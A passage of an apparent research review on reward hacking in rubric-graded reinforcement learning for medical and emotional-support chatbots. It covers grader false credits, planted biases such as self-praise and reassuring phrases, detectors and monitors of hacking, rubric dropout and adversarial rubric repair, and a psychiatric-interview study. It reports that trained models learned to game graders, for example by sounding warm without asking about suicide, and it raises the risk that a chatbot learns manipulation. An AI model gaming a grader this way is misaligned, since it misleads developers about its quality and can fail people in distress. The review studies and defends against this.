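HealthBench provides an independent check because neither its rubrics nor its prompts came from the training set. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score fell after step 200, losing about a fifth of what it had gained. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but the scores they list give 19%.) The model still finished well above its starting point, so training with the weak grader was better than not training, and the damage came from continuing too long. The decline did not show in the weak grader's own reward, which kept rising to the end.

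Larger models also learned to exploit the grader. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher marks from the panel, but in both, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion version.

On about 3,200 decisions in each field, the three panel members agreed with human experts at a macro F1 of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, reached 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper grader, reached 76 on the medical decisions. In training, it gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, so a developer who saw only the validation scores might underestimate the difference between the two graders. The researchers ran each configuration once, so they could not measure how much results vary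 between identical runs.

### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why the grader had gone wrong in each case, then used a smaller model to sort the descriptions. Nearly all of them fell into three kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented and show what each error would look like in a conversation about distress.

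| Error | Share of false credits | Criterion | Reply that earns credit | What the reply lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | Acknowledges the distress and asks directly about suicidal thoughts | "That sounds unbearable, and I'm sorry you're facing it alone." | The question about suicide |
| The grader treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Asks whether the user is safe right now | "I want you to be safe tonight." | Any question at all |
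| The grader accepts the right topic in place of the right content | 29.4% | Encourages the user to contact someone they have mentioned | "Connection matters so much for our wellbeing." | A suggestion to contact anyone |

All three replies are warm, but each leaves out what is hardest to say. If a grader accepted them, a chatbot could learn to sound concerned without ever asking a user about suicide.

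Better instructions may not prevent these errors. The grading prompt already included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, except for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including". Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should remove much of the first kind of error, because the grader then has to grade the suicide question separately, but it would do little about the other two kinds.

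The three kinds of error appeared in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these errors are general limits of grading by rubric, not weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 described every failure and would tend to use similar terms whichever grader made the mistake.

### A correct grader with an incomplete rubric

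In all of those cases the grader failed. In rubric failure, the rubric itself leaves out something that matters, so a better grader would not help.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the version trained on medical questions under the strong grader. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

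| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

The average reply grew from about 2,100 characters (roughly 350 words) to about 5,800 (roughly 950 words). The rubrics encouraged longer replies because about 90% of their weight was on things a reply should contain, such as a particular fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

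The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that replies met, such as "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider", rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. This was the largest gain of any category, yet the safety rating fell slightly. This result is the most relevant to wellbeing because suggesting professional help is also a standard item in rubrics for supportive conversation, and a model could satisfy it with the same sentence in every reply, whether or not it suited the person.

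The longer replies also made more false claims. Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more of the "contains" criteria made more claims in total and more false ones, but the share of false claims was no higher. The trained model apparently made more false claims only because it made more claims overall.

However, the graders without the rubric were not neutral. Their instructions named the qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter accurate reply. Rubric training had produced long lists, so some of the 78.4% reflects that last instruction. No clinician or user compared the replies. The direction of the result is believable, since relevance and accuracy fell as well as conciseness, but its size depends on the graders' instructions.

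The drop was also much smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 and the safety rating did not change. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its rubrics, which give more weight to what a reply should avoid. That can't explain the ratings, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and these graders did not use them. A more likely reason is that the replies to HealthBench's prompts grew less, from about 2,100 characters to about 3,400.

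Errors by the grader made the problems caused by flawed rubrics worse. The overall rating of the medical replies fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. For the science replies, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Biases that researchers planted

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of the replies or when hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. One grader scored each reply against the rubric, a second checked for a single habit, and replies with that habit earned a bonus of 0.5. Because the researchers kept the two scores separate, they could see when the total was rising only because of the bonus.

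Earlier projects had reported models that exploited graders' bias toward long, flattering or self-congratulatory replies. Wang and colleagues planted one of these biases, which favoured replies that ended with praise for how well they had met the request. They also planted three others, which favoured particular words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, and a fixed format. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of general instructions).

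Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the model did not learn to use reassuring phrases when following general instructions or the fixed format when answering health questions. The researchers suspect that it wrote these too rarely on those tasks for training to reinforce them.

How long hacking took to begin depended on how the habit was related to reply quality. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had started. The ratio divides the odds that a good reply shows the habit by the odds that a poor reply does, so a value above 1 means the habit is more common in good replies.

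| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words ("empower") | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of prompts, the model found a habit sooner the more often it accompanied good replies. A plausible reason is that training reinforces the habit along with the good replies it appears in, even without the bonus. Each set has only three habits, so the pattern could be partly luck, but it held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

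This matters for supportive chatbots because warmth and good support probably go together in most of their replies before training. If so, a chatbot trained with a grader that overrates reassuring phrases would learn to use them early, and the change would look like an improvement. But a real grader's bias is probably weaker than a bonus worth half the full rubric score, so the effect might take longer than 68 steps to appear.

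The planted biases also led to lower HealthBench scores than training without a bias, which raised the model's score from 42.8% to 47.4%. Training with the bias towards reassuring phrases raised it only to 43.2%, and training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1%.

A general test judged by another model could miss this damage. The model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7% on a strict test of following instructions, against 33.3% for the cleanly trained model. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5% against 8.5%), where a language model compares replies to difficult prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favor the same habits.

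### Finding the moment it begins

Wang and colleagues also tested whether software could detect when hacking began from an ordinary training log. Their detector is a language model with tools for searching the log and running calculations. It gets the prompts, rubrics, replies, step numbers and total scores, but not the separate scores that reveal the planted bias. It compares early replies with late ones to identify a habit that may have spread, then counts that habit at several steps to narrow down when it began to increase sharply.

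The best version detected hacking in all six runs and cost about five cents per run. Its estimate of when hacking started was off from the reference by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but located the start less precisely. A simpler monitor read three replies, one at a time, at each of 16 points in training. It missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, whether or not it could see the scores.

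The simpler monitor probably failed because each reply looked fine on its own. A health answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more questions is unremarkable, and only the sudden frequency of the phrase reveals the problem. A clinician who reads a sample of a chatbot's latest replies could easily miss the change. Clinicians would have a better chance of noticing it if they compared replies from early and late in training.

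The detector was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying what the model had learned. One version labelled the reassuring phrases "meta commentary padding" and another labelled them "verbosity inflation". A developer who used either label to fix the grader would start by addressing the wrong problem. All six runs contained hacking, each with a single planted bias, so these tests can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm or how well it would work with several biases at once.

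### Stopping before the replies get worse

Using a better grader is the simplest remedy and had the largest measured effect. But it is expensive, because the grader has to mark every reply at every training step. In the next experiment, the model that checked the results cost 20 times as much per word as the model that supplied the reward.

A developer who has to use the cheaper grader can still stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, that needs no grader at all. They put the rubric in the trained model's own instructions and have it write ten replies to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds those replies when it can see the rubric and when it can't. The gap is the average difference per token (a token is a word or part of one):

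$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of reply without the rubric as it would with it. When the gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the medical runs with the weak grader, across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best possible. Relying on the weak grader's own reward would have meant stopping at or near the end, with a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. These differences are small, and they suggest that early stopping limits the damage from a poor grader but does not replace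 a good one.

Like the panel, the method can't detect rubric failure, because it measures how closely the model follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet when the frontier models compared replies from the final and original models without the rubric, they preferred the original model's.

In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical prompts when the model's instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric in its instructions, the model never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak grader. Where the same criteria apply to every conversation, as they do in some emotional support projects, a developer could include them in the chatbot's instructions and measure how much training still adds.

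### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. The grader scored all 16 replies to a prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the comparison fair. Evaluation used the full rubric.

Leaving out criteria at random might help because it makes the training signal noisier for a reply that depends on one trick than for a reply that is better in several ways. Suppose one reply leads its group because it meets a single criterion worth 10 points, and another because it meets five criteria worth 2 points each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 5 points on average. But the first reply's lead is either 10 points or nothing, with a standard deviation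 of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and not as a proven explanation.

One experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the grader to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' replies to questions outside the training set. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same replies rose to 72%. The table shows Claude's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

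| Model size (parameters) | Medical, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The best scores reached during training were much the same with and without dropout, so a developer who could reliably stop at the peak would gain little from dropout.

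The medical gains are uncertain. For the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues had two runs with the same settings, which scored 26.2 (the figure in the table) and 23.1. The second score is slightly below the 23.2 that the model reached without dropout, and the gap between the two runs was as large as the biggest medical gain. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

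The same problem affects an extension called block dropout, which removes similar criteria together. This is sensible because, if ordinary dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, two criteria that state the same requirement in different words both disappear only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Yang, Guo and colleagues report gains over ordinary dropout for every model size and both fields, including 2.8 points for the 4-billion model on medical questions, but they compare against the weaker of two ordinary runs. Neither block run beats the stronger ordinary run.

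Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies, the opposite of dropout, also gave worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Dropout would suit a wellbeing rubric poorly. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, but some rubrics for emotional support have only five, so if at least three must be kept, at most two can be dropped. More seriously, a reply that failed to ask about suicide would not be penalized whenever that criterion was dropped. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt criteria that must always count, but they have not tested this.

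### Attacking the rubric before training

Researchers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before any model trains on it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, that does this with several language models. One writes a deliberately bad reply that meets every criterion. A second checks that the reply earns full marks, and a third checks that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad reply loses marks, and a reviewer confirms that the revision kept the sound criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a reply that named Paris but placed it in Asia earned full marks because the rubric required only the capital of France.

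The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better reply 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The bad replies seem to be important, because accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a reply.

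Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 general chat prompts. Models trained with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a narrow margin. They kept their lead when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which the researchers describe as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The researchers did not count false credits during training, which would have been direct evidence.

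This approach looks more promising for wellbeing than its modest results suggest, because it targets rubric failure. In the earlier example of a user whose closest friend has died, a model told to write a harmful reply that still meets the criterion on human contact could well suggest calling that friend. In RubricArmor a language model decides whether the fault is serious, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes would carry over into the rubric. A clinician could make that decision instead, which would be too expensive for thousands of separate rubrics but practical for a short list of reusable criteria.

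*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics but does not offer a remedy. Its 169 tasks have no honest definite answer, and each comes with a few documents and a list of claims that the documents do and don't support. One language model writes a rubric for the task, a second writes a reply intended to score as high as possible on it, and a third scores both that reply and an honest one. The rubric fails if the second model's reply makes unsupported claims and scores at least as high as the honest reply.

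One task required a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents contained no such figure. One rubric criterion gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that the chance must be zero because there were no trials. A reply that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while the honest reply, explaining that the documents could not support any figure, scored 36.

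On the 150 tasks that all 11 rubric-writing models attempted, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed. On 45 harder tasks, between 36% and 98% failed, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based on the lists of supported claims never failed on the 45 tasks. This result was almost guaranteed, since the same lists decided what counted as a failure, but it shows that a good rubric for these tasks is possible.

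The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for unsupported claims. Qin and colleagues got rates of 33%, 76% and 67% from three set-ups of the checker, using the same rubrics, replies and scores each time. The ranking of rubric writers is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

People in distress often ask questions that a chatbot can't know the answer to, such as whether a partner will come back or whether they will ever feel normal again. A criterion like "gives a clear, reassuring answer" would reward the chatbot for promising a good outcome anyway. Qin and colleagues report that adding explicit safety guidance to the instructions for writing rubrics did not close the gap, so clinicians would need to check such criteria themselves.

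### What would carry over to conversations about distress

The way training amplifies errors should carry over to wellbeing rubrics, because it depends on GRPO and a fallible grader, not on the subject. The three kinds of false credit should carry over too, because they concern how graders read criteria. The exploitation rates would not, because they come from small models, automated rubrics with dozens of criteria, and questions where longer answers usually meet more criteria. A rubric for supportive conversation might reward an open question or a mention of friends, and a model could learn to include one in every reply without writing longer replies.

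The reference panel is the hardest part to transfer to wellbeing. On medical questions, a frontier model can often detect when a smaller grader has credited a fact that isn't in the response. But in the MentalAlign-70k study, all four model graders gave higher empathy scores than the human experts did. The exploitation rate counts credit as false only when the whole panel rejects it, so it misses undeserved credit that the panel would also give. A wellbeing chatbot could therefore exploit the graders' shared leniency throughout training while its measured exploitation rate stayed low.

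Clinicians could replace the panel for a sample of the new credits. If they checked 300 credits at one point in training and rejected 40%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to detect a rise like the one from 39% to 65%. They would also have far less to read than if they marked whole conversations, because each decision concerns one criterion. They would first have to agree on what counts as meeting the criteria that clinicians dispute, such as boundaries.

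These experiments scored one reply at a time. When training uses whole conversations, the chatbot can also exploit the simulated user. If the simulated user calms down whenever the chatbot sounds warm, the chatbot can learn to sound warm to trigger that reaction, and the grader will score a transcript in which the user appears to feel better.

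## Training on clinical rubrics checked by blinded psychiatrists

In the training experiments above, stronger models checked the grader. In a study of psychiatric intake interviews, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google DeepMind used psychiatrists instead, who scored transcripts from before and after training without knowing which were which. The grader scored the same transcripts, so the study shows how well clinicians and a grader agree about a model trained against that grader.

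### Training with simulated patients

The chatbot was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 48,243 psychiatric cases to specifications designed by clinicians, and Gemini 3 Flash played the patients. Automated checks removed contradictory and near-duplicate cases, but clinicians did not review the training cases individually. Just over half of the training used other material, mostly general medical consultations.

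The simulated patients hold information back, as real ones often do. In one test case, a software developer's employer has demanded a psychiatric check after he sent grandiose emails to its executives. He says how little he sleeps only if asked. He mentions the high dose of prednisone that triggered his mania only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for the question. The simulator also updates each patient's mood and truthfulness after every message, so a patient can deny something early on and admit it when asked again later.

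At the end of the interview, the chatbot submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a management plan and a clinical note. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores these and the transcript on 28 items in five categories. Management and diagnosis each have a weight of 3, alliance with the patient and psychiatric assessment each have 2, and documentation has 1. In training, the grader used a more finely divided version of the same categories. The reward combines the rubric score, which runs from 0 to 1, with penalties:

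$$R = 3\,R_{\text{clinical}} - F_{\text{critical}} - F_{\text{safety}} - E$$

$F_{\text{critical}}$ is the largest penalty for faults such as inventing facts (2.0) or recommending a treatment that is dangerous for this patient (3.0). $F_{\text{safety}}$ is the largest penalty for faults such as missing a warning sign (2.0) or underrating the urgency of a case (1.5). $E$ covers technical errors and interviews of 30 turns or more. An interview that scores 0.8 on the rubric but recommends a dangerous drug gets $2.4 - 3.0 = -0.6$, which is worse than a faultless interview that scores 0 on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics that put far less weight on faults.

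On 127 test cases with simulated patients, training raised the average rubric score from 0.379 to 0.706 and cut the average penalty from 1.80 to 0.94. In the formula, the higher rubric score added 0.98 points and the lower penalty added 0.86, nearly half of the total improvement. The grader found invented facts in 46.5% of the untrained model's interviews and 3.1% of the trained model's.

### Sixty pairs of consultations

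For the human check, Schmidgall and colleagues used 60 of the 127 cases. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in text chats. The same psychiatrist played a given patient twice, once with each version of the chatbot, in random order and at least 48 hours apart. Both versions had the same instructions and tools. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the 120 transcripts against an answer key, on 18 items adapted from a British clinical examination (PACES) and four items about the diagnosis. Each transcript had one scorer, and nobody scored both transcripts of a pair or knew that the transcripts came in pairs.

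The researchers report that the psychiatrists who reviewed the cases beforehand agreed closely, with an AC1 of 0.93. But the reviewers passed 96.2% of the criteria, and at that rate an AC1 of 0.93 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.1. The AC1 shows that the reviewers found few problems with the cases, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have spotted the same flaws.

The trained model's transcript had the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%, 95% interval 64% to 87%). The model's average on the clinical-skills items rose from 2.32 to 3.04 out of 5, where 3 means "satisfactory". The scorers rated its list of diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of cases, up from 33.3%, and its treatment recommendations as comprehensive and appropriate in 46.7%, up from 26.7%.

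This is better evidence than a rising reward, because the improvement held with different patients and different judges. But the chatbot started from a weak baseline, and the study did not compare it with human clinicians or larger models. The study also did not include a version trained on the rubric without simulated conversations, so it can't show how much the simulated patients contributed.

### The grader and the psychiatrists on the same transcripts

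Across the 60 cases, the rank correlation between the grader's scores and the psychiatrists' scores was 0.58 for the trained model and 0.57 for the untrained one, so training against the grader did not visibly weaken its overall agreement with clinicians. However, the correlation was lower for the trained model in each of the four clinical categories, falling from 0.54 to 0.33 for alliance and communication. The intervals are wide and overlap, so these differences could be due to chance.

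A developer is usually more interested in whether training helped on a particular case. The correlation for the case-by-case difference between the two versions' scores was 0.40. Agreement was weakest on management, one of the two most heavily weighted categories, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.31, perhaps partly because the psychiatrists rated it with a single item.

The improvement was also larger in the grader's scores than in the psychiatrists'. The researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains across pairs, which gives 1.48 for the grader and 0.71 for the psychiatrists. If the gains follow a bell curve, the trained model should win about 76% of pairs at a standardized gain of 0.71 and about 93% at 1.48. It won 77% of pairs when the psychiatrists scored them (46 pairs) and 92% when the grader did (55 pairs), so the standardized gains and the win counts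 are two descriptions of the same result.

Some of the gap between 1.48 and 0.71 comes from the design. Two different psychiatrists scored each pair, so differences in their strictness added noise that the grader's marks did not have. Noise could explain the whole gap only if it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the gains the psychiatrists measured. That is possible, because the single-rater reliability of 0.269 in the study by Jafari and colleagues implies about as much noise, although those psychiatrists were rating single replies on more disputed qualities. With one scorer per transcript, nobody can tell how much of the gap is noise and how much comes from the grader scoring too high.

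Interview length may help explain why the grader's scores differed from the psychiatrists'. The trained model's interviews with human patients ran to a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model. Gains in the grader's scores tended to be larger in cases where the interview grew most (a correlation of 0.41), while gains in the psychiatrists' scores showed little such pattern (0.18, with an interval that includes zero). Longer interviews gather more information, so the grader's pattern is not necessarily a bias, but the psychiatrists evidently gave less credit for the added length.

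### A kappa below zero

Each rater's scores also imply a preferred version in every pair. The table counts the preferences.

| | Psychiatrists prefer trained | Psychiatrists prefer untrained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers trained | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Grader prefers untrained | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 14 | 60 |

They agreed on 41 of 60 pairs, or 68.3%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance from the totals:

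$$p_e = \frac{55}{60}\cdot\frac{46}{60} + \frac{5}{60}\cdot\frac{14}{60} = 0.722 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.683 - 0.722}{1 - 0.722} = -0.14$$

The negative kappa is weak evidence that the grader does worse than chance. Of the 60 pairs, the grader preferred the trained model in 55 and the psychiatrists in 46, so kappa could only lie between -0.14 and 0.46, and each additional pair on which both preferred the untrained model would raise it by 0.12. If the grader's five choices of the untrained model were unrelated to the psychiatrists' 14, the two sets would still have no pairs in common about a quarter of the time. All five were near-ties, in which the grader's two scores differed by about 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

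The 95% interval for kappa that Schmidgall and colleagues report, from -0.23 to -0.03, excludes zero but does not show that the grader and the psychiatrists truly disagree more than chance would predict. They calculated it by repeatedly redrawing pairs from the same 60. In none of the 60 do both raters prefer the untrained model, so no redrawn sample can contain such a pair, and every sample gives a kappa of zero or less. The correlation of 0.40 on the size of the gains suggests some agreement between the raters.

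In 14 pairs in the table, the psychiatrists scored the untrained model higher, and the grader flagged none of them. Some of those 14 probably reflect a strict scorer rather than a worse interview. Even so, a developer using this grader to look for cases that training had made worse would have found only five near-ties, and the psychiatrists preferred the trained model in all five.

### How simulated patients inflate the gain

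The researchers also ran the 60 cases with simulated patients and had the same grader score them. This separates the effect of the patient from the effect of the judge.

| Who played the patient | Who scored | Standardized gain | Correlation with the psychiatrists' gains, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | - |
| Psychiatrist | Grader | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| Simulated patient | Grader | 2.11 | 0.09 |

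Training raised the grader's rubric score by 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and by 0.34 when the patients were simulated. Even before training, the model scored 0.10 higher with simulated patients than with psychiatrists, so simulated patients were probably easier to interview. After training, the gap was 0.23. The extra 0.13 is what one would expect if the chatbot had learned habits that work on this particular simulator.

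The chatbot also held longer interviews with psychiatrists than with simulated patients, with a median of 60 turns compared with 16. A 60-turn interview would have received the full length penalty in training, so the psychiatrists often judged interviews of a kind that training had discouraged. The human patients also used a different chat interface, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the patients.

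In the last row of the table, the simulated interviews give almost no information about which cases improved. Noise explains some of this. When the researchers ran each case four times, the gain on one run correlated only moderately (0.41) with the average of the other three. Still, they seem right to conclude that simulated tests can show which of two models is better, but not by how much or for which patients.

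Changing the grader had an effect of similar size. The published score for the 127 simulated cases combines the rubric and the penalties on a scale from 0 to 1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, training raised the score from 0.294 to 0.564, a gain of 0.270. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, it rose from 0.278 to 0.443, a gain of 0.165. The two graders' scores differed mainly for the trained model.

That pattern could mean that the model learned the preferences of the grader it trained against, or that the outside grader is stricter with good interviews. The published scale involves squaring, which stretches differences at the top, but undoing the squaring still leaves a fall of about a third. GPT-5.6-Luna did not score the interviews with human patients, so it is unclear whether the smaller gain in its scores is closer to the psychiatrists' view. The researchers also note that two models from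 different companies can favor the same style.

### Empathy, rapport and alliance

On the 127 simulated cases, the grader's largest gain was in alliance and communication, from 0.321 to 0.827. This category matters most for emotional support, but the human evidence for it is mixed.

| Measure | Who rated it | Change after training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance and communication (0 to 1) | Grader, simulated patients | +0.51 | Yes |
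| Fosters a relationship (1 to 5) | Psychiatrists reading transcripts | +0.20 | No |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | Psychiatrists playing patients | +0.50 | Yes |
| Builds rapport (share of interviews) | Psychiatrists playing patients | +20 points | Yes |
| Expresses care and commitment (share of interviews) | Psychiatrists playing patients | +28 points | Yes |
| Patient questionnaire (1 to 5) | Psychiatrists playing patients | +0.22 | No |
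| Working Alliance Inventory (1 to 5) | Psychiatrists playing patients | -0.03 | No |

Fostering a relationship was the only one of the 18 clinical-skills items that did not improve significantly. The psychiatrists who read the transcripts did think the chatbot responded better to emotions, and those who played the patients noticed more empathy and rapport. The grader's category is broader than the relationship item. It combines relationship building with gathering information, responding to emotions, and agreeing on tasks and goals, so a chatbot can score well on it by conducting an organized and considerate interview.

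The Working Alliance Inventory is a questionnaire for psychotherapy patients, with items about whether the therapist and patient have agreed on goals. The psychiatrists marked every item as not applicable in 50 of the 120 interviews, and only 21 pairs had usable scores for both versions. With so few pairs, the comparison could miss a large effect in either direction. Schmidgall and colleagues call it inconclusive and describe the other gains as procedural communication and structured empathic responding, not as evidence that an alliance had formed.

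Much of the gain in the grader's scores came from the simulated patients. On the 60 cases, its standardized gain for alliance was 1.83 with simulated patients and 0.90 with human ones, where it became the smallest gain of the four clinical categories. The gain in the psychiatrists' ratings on the most comparable items was 0.52. The trained model's alliance scores with simulated patients also had almost no correlation with its scores with human patients in the same cases (0.09), while the correlation for psychiatric assessment was 0.62.

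The difference may arise because the simulator's instructions specify how the patient opens up in response to a clinician's empathy. A human patient responds less predictably, even when played by a psychiatrist from a script.

Across all the human interviews, the grader's alliance scores correlated with the patients' own ratings of empathy and concern at 0.50, the same as the scores of the psychiatrists who read the transcripts. The grader was worse at telling which cases had improved, at 0.29 against 0.45 for the psychiatrists.

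### Failures that remained

To test safety, the researchers wrote 256 difficult cases in which patients hide a crisis behind a minor complaint, invent symptoms or press for a drug. The trained model failed to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care in 33 cases (12.9%), compared with 30.5% for the untrained model. It missed a warning sign of acute harm in 6.2% of cases (down from 10.9%) and recommended a dangerous treatment in 0.8% (down from 6.2%).

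The 12.9% failure rate may understate the problem among patients who needed urgent care. It is calculated over all 256 presentations, whose categories include attempts to manipulate the chatbot in which the patient may not be in danger. A model from the same family as the training grader counted the failures, and no psychiatrist checked them. The rate also doesn't predict how often the chatbot would fail in ordinary use, because these patients were designed to cause failures.

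Most of the remaining failures were omissions. The trained model left out at least one important question in 60.6% of the 127 simulated interviews, compared with 96.9% before training. A filter on the chatbot's output can block a dangerous prescription, but it can't fix the chatbot's failure to ask a question that would have revealed a suicide plan. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore want safeguards outside the model, such as a checklist that keeps the interview open until the chatbot has asked the required questions, and a clinician who reviews every case.

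The researchers say the system is not ready for unsupervised use. Psychiatrists who play patients may present symptoms in an orderly, textbook way, and all the consultations were text conversations in English that followed US clinical norms. They also warn that a chatbot rewarded for getting guarded people to open up might learn manipulative ways of doing so, which none of the study's measures would show directly.

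### Two related projects

The psychiatric study adapts a method developed for general medicine in *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026). *ResidencyRL* trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations, with a reward based on 26 graded items and deductions for safety faults. Blinded clinicians who compared the trained and untrained versions side by side preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. That is higher than the 76.7% in the psychiatric study, but a clinician who judges both consultations applies the same standard to each, which removes much of the noise described above.

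Management made up a third of the *ResidencyRL* reward, more than any other component. Clinicians preferred the trained model's management plans in 75.3% of cases, but its information gathering in 90.7%. In the psychiatric study, too, psychiatrists' ratings showed the smallest standardized gain on management (0.31, compared with 1.10 in the grader's ratings). When models train on simulated patients, they seem to learn to ask more questions more easily than they learn to decide what to do with the answers.

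In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on exam-style questions. The reward came from ClinRM, a grader trained on 18,569 question-and-answer pairs based on psychiatry articles to apply a rubric written by five psychiatry experts. To validate ClinRM, three clinicians compared 521 pairs of responses. ClinRM's choice matched the clinicians' in 71.7% of pairs on clinical accuracy, 97.2% on organization and 100% on clarity.

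Those figures count only the pairs in which both ClinRM and the clinicians had a preference, which leaves 205 of the 521 pairs for accuracy, 72 for organization and 152 for clarity. The figures therefore leave out disagreements in which only one of the two had a preference, although these would still affect the reward in training.

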